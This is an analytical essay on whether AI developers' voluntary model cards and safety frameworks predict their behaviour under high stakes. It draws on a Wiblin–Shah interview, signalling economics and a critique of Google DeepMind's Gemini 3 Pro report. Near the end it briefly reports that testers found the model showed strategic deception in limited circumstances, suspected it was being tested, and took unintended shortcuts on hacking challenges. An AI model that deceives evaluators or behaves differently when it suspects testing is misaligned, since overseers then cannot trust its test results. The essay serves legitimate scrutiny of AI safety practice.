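# Do AI companies' voluntary safety disclosures predict how they will act when the stakes are high?

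## What the disagreement is about

A model card is a document that an AI company publishes alongside a model. In it, the company describes what the model can do, how it tested the model and what risks it found. Some companies title theirs a system card or a frontier safety report, but here "model card" covers all of them. The best-known developers now include results from tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon.

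For most of the time that AI companies have published model cards, no law required them to. Some observers therefore treat the cards as evidence about the companies as well as the models. They reason that a company that voluntarily tells the public a good deal is showing how it will act once its models are dangerous. Rohin Shah, who leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task), thinks model cards are badly suited to this purpose. The disagreement matters to anyone who must decide today how far to trust an AI company in a few years' time.

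### Cards, frameworks and promises

Model cards began largely at Google, where Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each model they release. They were worried about bias, because commercial face recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women and the failures came to light only after people were using the systems. A card would list a model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its performance broken down by group. The paper gave two examples, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. By early 2024 the practice had spread enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse some 32,000 cards.

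The cards now in dispute are different because they were written to address catastrophic risks. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, the model's frontier safety report included a score of 11 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges and a section on whether people can follow the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version in September of that year. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability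 at which the company says it needs new protections. Nine contain conditions for halting a model's release, and eight contain conditions for halting its development. Companies can revise their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, the latest numbered 3.4.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future safety conduct that no law enforces. Companies often make these commitments in their frameworks, and they also make them jointly. The best-known joint set is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies agreed to that May and four more joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety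 in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, although publishing one is about the easiest of these promises to keep.

Some of these disclosures are no longer voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report at or before each release, according to the National Law Review, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that a model card can meet the disclosure duties. Companies still choose how far to go beyond the legal minimum.

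### Wiblin and Shah

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recorded his interview with Shah on 4 December 2025, four weeks before that law took effect. The episode came out on 2 June 2026, according to Podfriend's listing for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Shah began by stressing that his opinions were his own and did not represent Google or Google DeepMind. He still has a stake in the dispute, because his employer publishes some of the reports in question and longer reports would take up his own team's time.

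The subject came up because Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads model cards closely, had accused Google DeepMind of burying inconvenient results in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Shah answered the specific complaints and said that the report exists mainly to record a formal decision that the model is safe to release. Wiblin then raised an argument he said he hears repeatedly. The people who make it concede that the current model is probably fine, but they say that some later model won't be, and that the only guide to how the company will behave then is how it behaves now. So they treat today's model cards as a measure of how serious a company is about safety and openness. On this view, the way to commit credibly "to be a good actor later on is to be a better actor now".

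There are good reasons to treat voluntary safety disclosures as evidence of how a company will act when the stakes are high. Nobody can observe how it acts in a situation that hasn't happened yet, and its own assurances are easy to give. Observers therefore have to rely on its present conduct, especially where it is free to choose. How much it discloses about its own tests is one of the few examples of such conduct that outsiders can see and compare from one model to the next. Observers who ignore this evidence will still form expectations about the company, but will base them on reputation or gut feeling.

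Shah replied by sorting the requests that outsiders make of companies. Some concern things that matter for actual safety, and companies deserve blame if they don't do them. Others amount to asking a company to "pay costs to signal allegiance" to people who worry about existential risk, and those he refuses. Wiblin thought "allegiance" unfair and offered "willingness to commit resources" instead. Shah wouldn't have that either, since the resources would go towards signalling future safety work and not towards safety. When Wiblin objected that observers have no crystal ball and can only go by the present, Shah agreed. They should go by the parts of the present that matter, he said, and he named several:

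- whether a company tests its models for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for deceptive behaviour by the models themselves;
- whether it reports the results to governments and other suitable outside bodies;
- whether it plans for the safety problems it will face later;
- whether it does research on the problems that AGI might bring.

The best case for his position is that judging a company on gestures risks wasting effort. If outsiders judge it on its testing and research, the world still has that work even if the forecast is wrong and the company behaves badly. Gestures would leave nothing of use in that case, and the people who made them could have spent those weeks on the real problem.

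Shah agrees that present conduct is all anyone has to go on, so both sides want to judge companies by what they do now. They differ over which conduct to count. As Wiblin pointed out, outsiders can't see most of what is on Shah's list, because companies test, plan and brief officials in private. Shah would therefore rely on experts. He would like outside auditors with enough access to inspect individual test questions and how the company graded them, though he isn't sure the political climate allows it. Failing that, he favours scorecards, and his favourite is AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs by himself. Stein-Perlman goes through governance documents, model cards and frontier safety reports sentence by sentence, so Shah's alternative to having the public read model cards still depends, for now, on what companies disclose in them.

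Shah does not think written commitments bind companies. Yet at another point in the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he finds Google's statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google is so wary of saying anything it might not keep to. Here too, he infers how a company will act from how it communicates now, but he relies on its caution, while Wiblin's observers would look for openness.

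### What counts as high stakes

How a company will act when its models become dangerous is hard to forecast, partly because it may also be under commercial pressure. In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model, and its tests show that the model gives people with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. The company's framework names that ability as a threshold. OpenAI's framework, in the text that METR reproduces, has a similar threshold and says OpenAI will hold back a model that reaches it until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The hypothetical company needs three more months to get its safeguards ready. A rival is already ahead, customers are leaving, and the delay would cost billions of dollars.

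The stakes are high when acting safely or honestly would require a company to give up a great deal. A dangerous model alone doesn't create these conditions. If the safeguards were finished, or if no rival existed, the company could do the right thing while giving up little, and an observer would learn little from seeing it do so.

Things can go wrong without anyone at the company lying outright. The managers could release the model anyway. They could also reconsider the test, decide that real attackers would struggle more than the testers had assumed, and raise the threshold, and they might be right. Critics have accused Google DeepMind of shifting its standards on weapons in this way. Shah says the company's understanding of the threat had improved, but he grants that outsiders can't easily tell such an improvement from changing the standards for convenience. Honesty is also harder here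 than with a harmless model, because a frank model card would publish the very result that counts against release.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the argument over model cards mixes up three different claims. The first is a forecast that companies which disclose more today will act better when the stakes are high. The second is that model cards were designed to show how a company will act. The third is advice that outsiders should reward companies for disclosing more, by praising them, giving them business or choosing to work for them.

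The claim that model cards are meant to predict a developer's future behaviour is the easiest to check, and it looks false. Mitchell and colleagues describe how seven groups might use a card, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, and none of these uses is predicting what the developer will do. The closest they come is a remark that naming the developer lets readers infer possible conflicts of interest. Shah, who helps produce modern model cards, doesn't describe their purpose as prediction either.

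None of this affects whether disclosures predict how a company will act when the stakes are high. A lender may learn a lot about a borrower from years of rent payments, even though the borrower paid only to keep the flat. The record may be more useful because the borrower wasn't trying to impress a lender. Model cards could likewise reveal something about the people who wrote them, even if that was not their purpose.

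The advice doesn't follow from the forecast either. Once outsiders reward full cards, companies have a reason to write for the graders (this is close to Shah's fear of a culture of looking good), and the level of detail may stop predicting conduct even if it once did. The advice could also be sound even if the forecast is wrong. Wiblin suggested that detailed cards help researchers elsewhere build better tests, which would be a reason to welcome detail even if it predicted nothing about conduct. Shah saw "some substantial truth" in this, though he thinks research papers do that job better.

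The argument that Wiblin reports depends on the forecast and the advice, but not on the claim about purpose. Shah spends most of his reply on purpose and advice, and he is less clear about the forecast. Wiblin guessed that Shah would call model cards the wrong mechanism for the task, and Shah said yes, but he could have meant that the cards predict badly or only that other evidence predicts better. Even if he is right about what the cards are for and about wasted effort, the companies with the fullest cards could still be the ones that hold back a dangerous model.

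### The chain the forecast depends on

One imaginary company is careful and will accept large losses to avoid serious harm, even when nobody is watching. Another is opportunistic and acts carefully only while that is profitable. An outsider can't observe which is which, so a forecast based on their model cards works only if the cards help tell them apart.

The card can help predict how a company will act only if it reveals something about the company. Benchmark scores describe the model, while the company's choices show how it behaves, such as whether it published an unflattering result or explained a test in enough detail for an outsider to find flaws in it. If every company fills in the same template with the same kind of numbers, readers learn only about the models.

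What the card reveals must also be hard for an opportunistic company to copy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 podcast interview, Mowshowitz argues that a company can't fake results about a model's honesty for long. He says that if the card reports good scores and users find within 48 hours that the model lies, the company has fooled about twenty people for one day and made enemies of them. This argument works for behaviour that any user can check. It is much weaker for tests of help with biological weapons, which few outsiders can repeat, and it doesn't apply to results that the company left out. An opportunistic company whose model is harmless also has no need to fake anything, and can publish an honest and thorough card as easily as a careful company can.

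Finally, whatever trait the card reveals has to last under pressure. The card was published when candour took some staff time and risked a week of criticism on social media, but it is being used to predict what the company will do when candour would cost billions. By then, staff may have left, investors may have arrived, and a rival may have pulled ahead. A company may publish full cards for years because its safety staff care about them and nobody senior has a reason to object until a case like the invented one above arises.

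## What makes a signal believable

An opportunistic company can publish a thorough model card too, so observers need some reason to expect that it won't. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when they would have such a reason, using hiring as its example. Employers can't tell at an interview which applicants will be productive, but they can see who has a degree. Spence assumed that education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Employers can still use degrees to identify productive applicants, as long as getting one is less of a burden (in effort, boredom and fees) for those applicants than for everyone else. If the difference is large enough, less productive people will decide that the extra pay isn't worth the years of study.

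### Two kinds of company and one card

In the AI version, half the companies are careful and half are opportunistic. Outsiders trust a company with a thorough card if it is at least 50% likely to be careful, and they never trust a company without one. A careful company pays 2 (the units could be millions of dollars) for a thorough card, because it has already run the tests and only has to write them up. An opportunistic company pays 6, because it has to run tests it would have skipped and then deal with the results.

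Suppose trust is worth 4 to either kind of company because it brings customers, recruits and more patient regulators. A careful company gains 2 overall by publishing a thorough card. An opportunistic company would lose 2, so it doesn't publish one. Outsiders can therefore conclude that a company with a thorough card is careful.

If trust is worth 10, a careful company gains 8 by publishing the same card, and an opportunistic one gains 4 even though the card still costs it three times as much. Both therefore publish, and outsiders are back at even odds on which kind of company they face.

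With these costs, a card separates the two kinds of company only while trust is worth between 2 and 6. If the cost were 3 for both kinds, no value of trust would separate them. "Costly signal" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since a company can spend heavily on a card and show only that it is rich. A card's credibility depends on how much more it would cost the wrong kind of company, and on whether the reward would cover that cost. The reward for looking trustworthy can also grow. It is larger for a company with billions of dollars in contracts than for a small laboratory, so outsiders could learn less from the larger company's cards even as those cards get longer.

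AI can also shrink the differences in effort that make a signal believable. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* starts from Spence's point that a signal is informative when some senders need more knowledge and effort to produce it than others, and examines what happens when AI does the writing. In experiments on hiring and startup investing, giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent less accurate. Accuracy rose in some settings among applicants from non-English-speaking countries, so the effect depends on whom the software helps most. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes research on written job applications that found a shift in favour of low-ability workers once everyone could write well. An AI company can now produce a hundred polished pages with almost no effort, but it can't get real test results that way, so the length and polish of a card are weaker evidence than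 the experiments in it.

### When some opportunistic companies publish too

Signals rarely separate careful companies from opportunistic ones completely, so observers usually have to work with probabilities. Suppose there are 100 careful companies and 100 opportunistic ones, and that 90 of the careful and 60 of the opportunistic publish thorough safety disclosures. Careful companies then account for 90 of the 150 disclosures, so a thorough disclosure raises the probability that its publisher is careful from 50% to only 60%. If only 20 of the opportunistic companies publish one, the probability rises to 82% (90 out of 110).

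Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any starting point. If *p* is the share of companies that are careful, *c* the share of careful companies that publish and *o* the share of opportunistic companies that publish, then

probability of "careful" given a thorough card = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*o*).

Suppose an observer initially thinks that only one company in five is careful. After seeing a company publish an excellent card, the observer would put the chance that the company is careful at 27% in the weaker case and 53%, or about even, in the stronger.

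Outsiders can learn more from a missing model card than from a published one. In the weaker case, 50 companies don't publish and only 10 of those are careful, so the probability that a company is careful falls from 50% to 20% if it doesn't publish. Outsiders could therefore reasonably be alarmed by a bad or missing card even if they learn little from a good one. This asymmetry appears whenever most careful companies and most careless ones publish.

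Spence's own logic explains some of the copying. In the example where trust is worth 10, outsiders either trusted a company or didn't. If they instead trust it in proportion to the odds that it is careful, a card that everyone publishes earns only 5, and opportunistic companies lose 1 by publishing it. Some of them stop publishing, which makes the card more convincing and raises what it earns. This continues until two-thirds of opportunistic companies publish. A company with a card then has a 60% chance of being careful, so the card earns 6, which is exactly what it costs an opportunistic company to publish one.

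Nobody has measured these shares for AI companies. A thorough card supports the forecast Wiblin described only if few opportunistic companies publish one.

### Talk, facts and silence

A company can announce "we take safety seriously" just as easily when the statement is false. Careful and opportunistic companies both want to be trusted, so both will say it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such statements, known as cheap talk, can carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing.

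Suppose that a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only the company knows where. A regulator wants precautions to match the danger, while the company always wants them 10 points lower. The regulator can't rely on an exact figure, because the company would understate it. But the company can credibly report whether the danger is above or below a cutoff of 70. The regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". If the danger is exactly 70, the company wants precautions of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it does best by telling the truth on either side of the cutoff. The cutoff rises as the disagreement grows. Once the company wants precautions 25 points lower, no cutoff works and the regulator learns nothing.

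A company that is frightened of its own model may be believable when it privately asks officials for help, because at that point it wants what they want. Its word alone is much less believable when it describes its own character, since every company wants outsiders to think well of it.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when outsiders can check the facts, sellers who can keep quiet but can't get away with lying may end up revealing nearly everything. Suppose five companies have run the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume each scored the average, 3. The companies that scored 4 and 5 publish to show they did better. The silent ones now average 2, so the company with 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes too. Only the company with the worst score has nothing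 to gain by publishing, and outsiders can work out its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

This reasoning assumes that disclosure does the company no harm. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed what happens when it does, for instance because competitors learn something useful. If the harm from publishing is equivalent to 1.2 points, the companies with 5 and 4 still publish. The company with 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published, but it can get 2 by staying silent with the two companies below it. Outsiders then can't tell a middling result from a terrible one. AI companies can have legitimate reasons of this kind to stay silent, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could teach someone to build one.

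Outsiders also need to know that the company has a result to publish. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. If half of all companies never ran the test, and outsiders can't tell which half, a company with a bad score can pass for one that never ran it. With the same five scores, equally common, outsiders would rate a silent company at about 2.6. A company with a 3 would still publish, but companies with a 1 or 2 could hide their scores by staying silent. AI developers can do the same, because outsiders often don't know which experiments a developer ran before release. A safety framework that names the tests a company will run makes bad results harder to hide. If a listed test is missing from the model card, outsiders know that the company either didn't run it or didn't publish the result.

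Even complete unravelling would reveal only test scores, and a careful company may well own the model that scored 1. If outsiders always took silence to mean the worst, careful and opportunistic companies alike would publish everything to avoid suspicion. Disclosure reveals more about a company's character when it publishes a bad result that it could have hidden without anyone noticing. Even that isn't proof, since an opportunistic company might admit small failings so that people believe its larger claims.

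### Four ways to pay for credibility

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied costly signals to AI. It focuses mainly on how policymakers can show and read intentions during international competition, but one of its three case studies concerns companies that release large language models. The report sorts costly signals into four kinds, using a scheme from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), a paper on how states make threats believable. The scheme classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

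| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, once or in a stream | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping its word offsets some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can follow |

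The report defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. This fits tying hands but is too narrow for the rest of the list. Money spent on a testing facility, for example, is gone whether or not the company later backs down, and this difference matters for model cards.

By the day a model card comes out, the company has already paid for the tests and the staff time. Most of the card's cost is therefore sunk, and publishing it gives the company little new reason to behave well afterwards. Observers can learn only from the company's willingness to pay, so Spence's argument about the gap between 2 and 6 applies again. Publishing a card with every model adds an instalment cost. Quek points out that a sender cannot escape some instalments but can choose whether to keep paying others. Model cards that no law requires are the second kind, so a company that has published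 ten good ones can still skip the eleventh.

Some of the spending behind a card is a reducible cost, meaning that the company recovers part of it by following through. Quek gives the examples of a student who takes graduate courses before applying for a PhD and a partner who packs a suitcase before threatening to leave. Each has already done part of what following through would require. Similarly, a company that builds good tests for weapons-related abilities, and hires people who understand the results, has made it cheaper to handle a dangerous model properly later. If it never intends to act on such results, it has wasted much of the money.

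The distinction between sunk and reducible costs helps clarify the disagreement between Shah and the people Wiblin described. When Shah refuses to take on costs to signal allegiance, he is objecting mostly to sunk costs. He would judge a company by work such as misuse testing, planning and research on future safety problems, whose costs are largely reducible. This work is also evidence of intent, arguably better evidence than a longer card. But an opportunistic company can often recover the money some other way. Research into how models work may improve the product, and a frightening test result can make good publicity.

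A safety framework is mainly a company's attempt to tie its own hands. Writing one costs little, and a company that keeps to it faces no penalty. Breaking it can lead to embarrassment, lost customers or resignations, so the framework's strength depends on whether outsiders notice the breach and can punish it. For the hypothetical company with a dangerous model and a rival ahead of it, those losses would have to outweigh the billions that a three-month delay would cost in order to deter a breach. Vague wording reduces the penalty, as does the freedom to revise a framework before breaking it.

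A delayed release costs more. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies have only a few months after a release before competition reduces their margins, and that every week of delay shortens that time. CSET treats a delay as an instalment cost, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot as the example. That is right if the company has committed itself to waiting, but if it can change its mind at any time, outsiders know only what it has given up so far. They also can't easily tell why a company is waiting. If it is short of computing power, or the model doesn't work very well yet, the delay costs it little.

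Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a co-author of the CSET report and a former member of OpenAI's board, called a pause at OpenAI in August 2026 a positive sign. She cared that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than that they delay for a fixed period. That is a sensible test of safety, but it doesn't distinguish companies that choose to pause from those that pause only when they have to, and a company that chooses to pause reveals much more about its character.

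An outside audit combines several kinds of cost. The fee is a sunk cost, continuing access for the auditors is an instalment cost, and a promise to publish their findings ties the company's hands. An audit can also create the cost gap that Spence's model requires. A company with nothing to hide bears only the fee and some disruption, while one that has skipped tests or misdescribed results also faces the consequences when the auditors find out. This works only if the auditors can choose where to look and the company can't bury the report. An audit limited to questions the company picked would cost both kinds of company about the same.

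Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017 to test whether people respond to these costs as the theory suggests. Each participant read about a country that had threatened another over territory and had paid, or promised to pay, a cost of 0, 2 or 10. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. The experiments measured people's beliefs about imaginary countries, so they can't show whether those beliefs would have been right. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but the players who received it were no more likely to give way.

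Large rewards make a signal harder to believe. The simple version of Spence's model assumes that trust is worth the same to both kinds of company, but an opportunist may value it more because of what it can do once trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this argument about a country that might gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to reassure its rivals. An aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone than a restrained one does, so it will accept any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would, and wait until it has that power.

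Suppose, in the earlier example, that trust is worth 4 to a careful company but 24 to an opportunistic one, because the opportunist can later exploit people who have stopped checking. A card that costs the opportunist 6 would then leave it 18 ahead. The card would separate the two companies only if it cost the opportunist more than 24 and the careful company less than 4.

Patell and Guest note that tied hands also weaken if the sender becomes dominant, since a dominant state may no longer care what others think of it. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow that a state forfeits if it breaks its word, though they doubt that a deposit could be large enough and say the idea has little precedent. The argument about dominance applies less to AI companies, because they face courts, customers and governments that a dominant state would not. It applies most to a company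 that expects to become far more powerful than everyone else.

Outsiders can also misread a signal, or not notice it among everything else a company does. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. The full report's example is the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers interested in the model's risks thought well of it, but it was less effective as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors, including a fast track at Google for releasing products sooner. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT's release as a quiet research preview, but observers gave it more weight than the system card. They were probably right to, since it had a larger effect on how other companies behaved.

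### Signals among competitors

Most of these models have one sender, who chooses a signal on purpose. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) instead studies a whole industry over time, using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful habits spread and replace less successful ones. She uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers convey that their technology, and the way they build it, will be good for society. This includes model cards and audits, but also anything else that outsiders can see a company do.

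Rosenstock argues that a statement of principles can honestly describe what its writers intend and still be useless for predicting what the company will do. The people who write a model card may be sincere but have no say over the next release.

One view treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two ways of looking at the same thing. Some gazelles leap high into the air when they see a predator, which a slow gazelle can't do convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can copy the colours and get the same protection. A model card contains both claims that are hard to fake and claims that are easy to fake, since users can check what it says about the model's everyday behaviour but not what it says about the company's culture.

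Competition limits how much a company can sacrifice to send a signal. Some signals require no real change in behaviour, but Rosenstock points out that one requiring a large sacrifice may be incompatible with surviving in the market. Suppose that a careful company loses 2 by writing a thorough card and another 3 because rivals learn from it. If it gains only 4 in trust, it loses more than it gains, so it stops publishing too. Outsiders who take its silence as a sign of opportunism would be wrong. Asking companies for ever greater sacrifices as proof of good character could drive trustworthy companies out of the market.

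Signals can help companies cooperate if they deal with each other often enough. In a model that Rosenstock built with Cailin O'Connor, players choose between cooperating and taking advantage of each other, and a player who has cheated can apologise. Apologies help cooperation spread if they require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, if the players meet repeatedly, and if some players accept apologies before they have good grounds to. AI companies could apologise to each other, or to regulators, after a safety failure, but once the stakes are very high, it is much less clear whether they will have many more dealings after that.

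The main danger Rosenstock describes is misleading language that stops short of outright lying. A market can punish a trader who sells 2 kilograms of rice as 5, but it has more trouble with one who slightly shrinks a "unit" or a "bushel". A company can similarly weaken what it means by "thorough", "extensive" or "rigorous". It can also mislead with true statements, for example by stressing a measure on which its product did well and omitting a related one on which it did badly. Readers tend to assume that the information they are given is a fair sample. Rosenstock says companies invite that assumption when it suits them and fall back on ordinary commercial self-interest when it doesn't.

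Rewarding a signal can also make it unreliable. Her example is the story that British colonial authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and found people breeding them. Companies that earn praise for the number of tests in a model card would likewise add tests that are cheap to run and likely to produce good results.

Rosenstock thinks it is worth exploring whether the quantity of data a company offers could be a rough but useful sign of good intent, an idea close to the view Wiblin reported. She also warns that too much information can be less informative than the right kind. Her paper is theoretical and tests neither idea on real companies.

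Her practical advice draws on a problem that university teachers now face. They assign essays so that students will learn the material and show what they learned, but a chatbot can now write the essay. Policing every student makes them adversaries, and teachers probably can't rely on all of them to love learning. A better assignment is one that students can do well only by learning the material. The equivalent for a model card would be to ask companies for evidence they can produce only by testing properly, such as a complete record of the tests they ran, with enough of the questions and answers for outside experts to grade a sample themselves.

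## What model cards are written to do and what they leave out

Model cards contain far less than the complete test record that Rosenstock's advice would require. According to Shah, this is because companies write them for another purpose that doesn't need as much detail.

### A record of a decision, or an alarm

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah says frontier safety reports record the decision to release a model and also let the company tell the whole field something under its own brand. He used the Gemini 3 Pro report's section on the model's written reasoning for the second purpose.

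Neither use requires enough detail for an outsider to check the decision. Shah says that level of detail would take at least the rigour of an academic paper, and that a test is good enough to guide a decision well before it is good enough to publish. If a company describes a test that is still changing, its next report needs a section on why the results aren't comparable. When he asks policy specialists what they use the reports for, some say they value the detail on how Google tests for a particular risk, but they usually haven't heard of the paper that explains the test more fully.

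As Wiblin put it to Shah, critics want a company that finds a dangerous result to have to reveal it in the model card, even if it would rather not. A voluntary card can't guarantee this, because the company can leave out results, swap the test after seeing the score, or quietly change what counts as dangerous.

Other descriptions of model cards fall between these two positions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent cards with the STREAM reporting standard and argues that published results give the public evidence for a company's safety claims and let outside researchers examine its methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) begins by explaining that model cards are meant to provide "essential information" about the models, including their limitations and safety performance. A reader would expect that to include how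 the model performed in its tests as well as the fact that it passed, so Shah's narrower account doesn't fully answer the complaint that results are missing.

### The Gemini 3 Pro report

Google DeepMind's 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model with "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also uses lower alert thresholds to flag when a model may be getting close to those levels. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels and was acceptable to release. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3* (2025) that he doesn't think the model poses a frontier safety problem either, but he complains that the report makes it needlessly hard to see why.

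Mowshowitz objected first to the results on persuasion. Google DeepMind had recruited 610 people through an online platform. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with arguments about it. The researchers then measured how far their opinions had moved and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Google DeepMind published the results as odds ratios, including the 3.44 and 3.57 that he cites.

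An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of success without giving either group's success rate. If the flashcards changed 1% of minds, an odds ratio of 3.5 would mean the chatbot changed about 3.4%. If the flashcards changed half of them, the chatbot would have changed 78%. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier paper behind the study published its baselines, and he assumes Google doesn't want people to know the real figures. The report also states that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't give either rate.

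Shah couldn't say much about this because a separate team ran the study. He guessed that the team had published the graph it thought most important and hadn't considered how outside critics would criticize it. He expected a fuller paper in 2026 and was confident that nobody was trying to hide anything. His account is plausible, but the figures are still missing. Outsiders can check the study's design and size, but not the claim that its results were nowhere near the alert threshold, because the report doesn't give the threshold.

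Mowshowitz's second objection concerned hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google DeepMind's older test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this score put it above the alert threshold. The company then cited a newer set of 13 challenges, each simulating a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, which the company took as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. It looked to Mowshowitz as if the model had passed the old test and the company had then cleared it using a new one that nobody outside could see.

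The report gives Gemini 3 Pro's score on the newer test, 0 out of 13, although Shah recalled in the interview that the complaint was about a lack of quantitative results for that test. It includes almost nothing to help readers interpret the score. A model that failed at the last stage of every attack would get the same zero as one that made no progress. The report omits how far Gemini 3 Pro got and what score would have changed the decision.

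Shah replied that the newer test was still being developed and its details were likely to change, but he was confident it was good enough to rule out the critical level. Wiblin suggested that a cynic would find it convenient for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to describe. Shah answered that a useful description would have to be as detailed as a paper. That is a better reason for leaving out the design of the challenges than for leaving out a count of the stages the model completed.

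They also disagreed about two of the 11 solved challenges, in which the model found an unintended shortcut. Mowshowitz thought the report should have treated this as more troubling. Shah said the team had counted both as successes, which makes the model look more dangerous, and that he would have taken the shortcut himself without thinking of it as cheating. Outsiders can settle part of this from the published numbers. Without those two challenges, the model still solved 9, well above the Gemini 2.5 models' 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the hacking alert. But outsiders can't judge whether the shortcuts were a bad sign in themselves, because they can't examine the transcripts, as Google DeepMind's experts did.

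The third objection was that safety standards seem to rise as the models improve. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it hadn't. In September 2025 the company revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Under the revised framework, the later Gemini 3 Pro didn't set off the alert, although it had improved on Deep Think in one published set of biology questions and shown no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting.

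Shah's defence was that the company had come to understand the threat better. This relies on the idea that each new model shows developers where abilities are really growing, and so what to test. He called it a bit unfortunate that such learning is "not that easily distinguishable" from moving the goalposts.

Readers know that Deep Think, the older model, set off the alert under the old standard, and that Gemini 3 Pro didn't under the new one. They don't know how Gemini 3 Pro would have done under the old standard, or Deep Think under the new. Google DeepMind could have published those two results without revealing anything about weapons, and readers could then have seen how much of the change came from the standard and how much from the model. They would still need experts to judge whether the new standard is better.

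Some evidence counts against the cynical reading. The same revision left the hacking alert in place for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind kept its safeguards against weapons misuse as a precaution. A company that wanted only to make its model look safe would probably have declared it safe in both areas.

The report also includes unflattering findings that Google DeepMind could probably have left out without anyone noticing, which is some evidence of candour. Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". An appendix shows that the model's outputs sometimes expressed suspicion that it was in an artificial environment, and quotes a statement that its "trust in reality is fading". But the report doesn't name the outside testers or give enough detail for anyone to repeat their work. It also says the company considered preliminary results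 from a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, but doesn't give those results.

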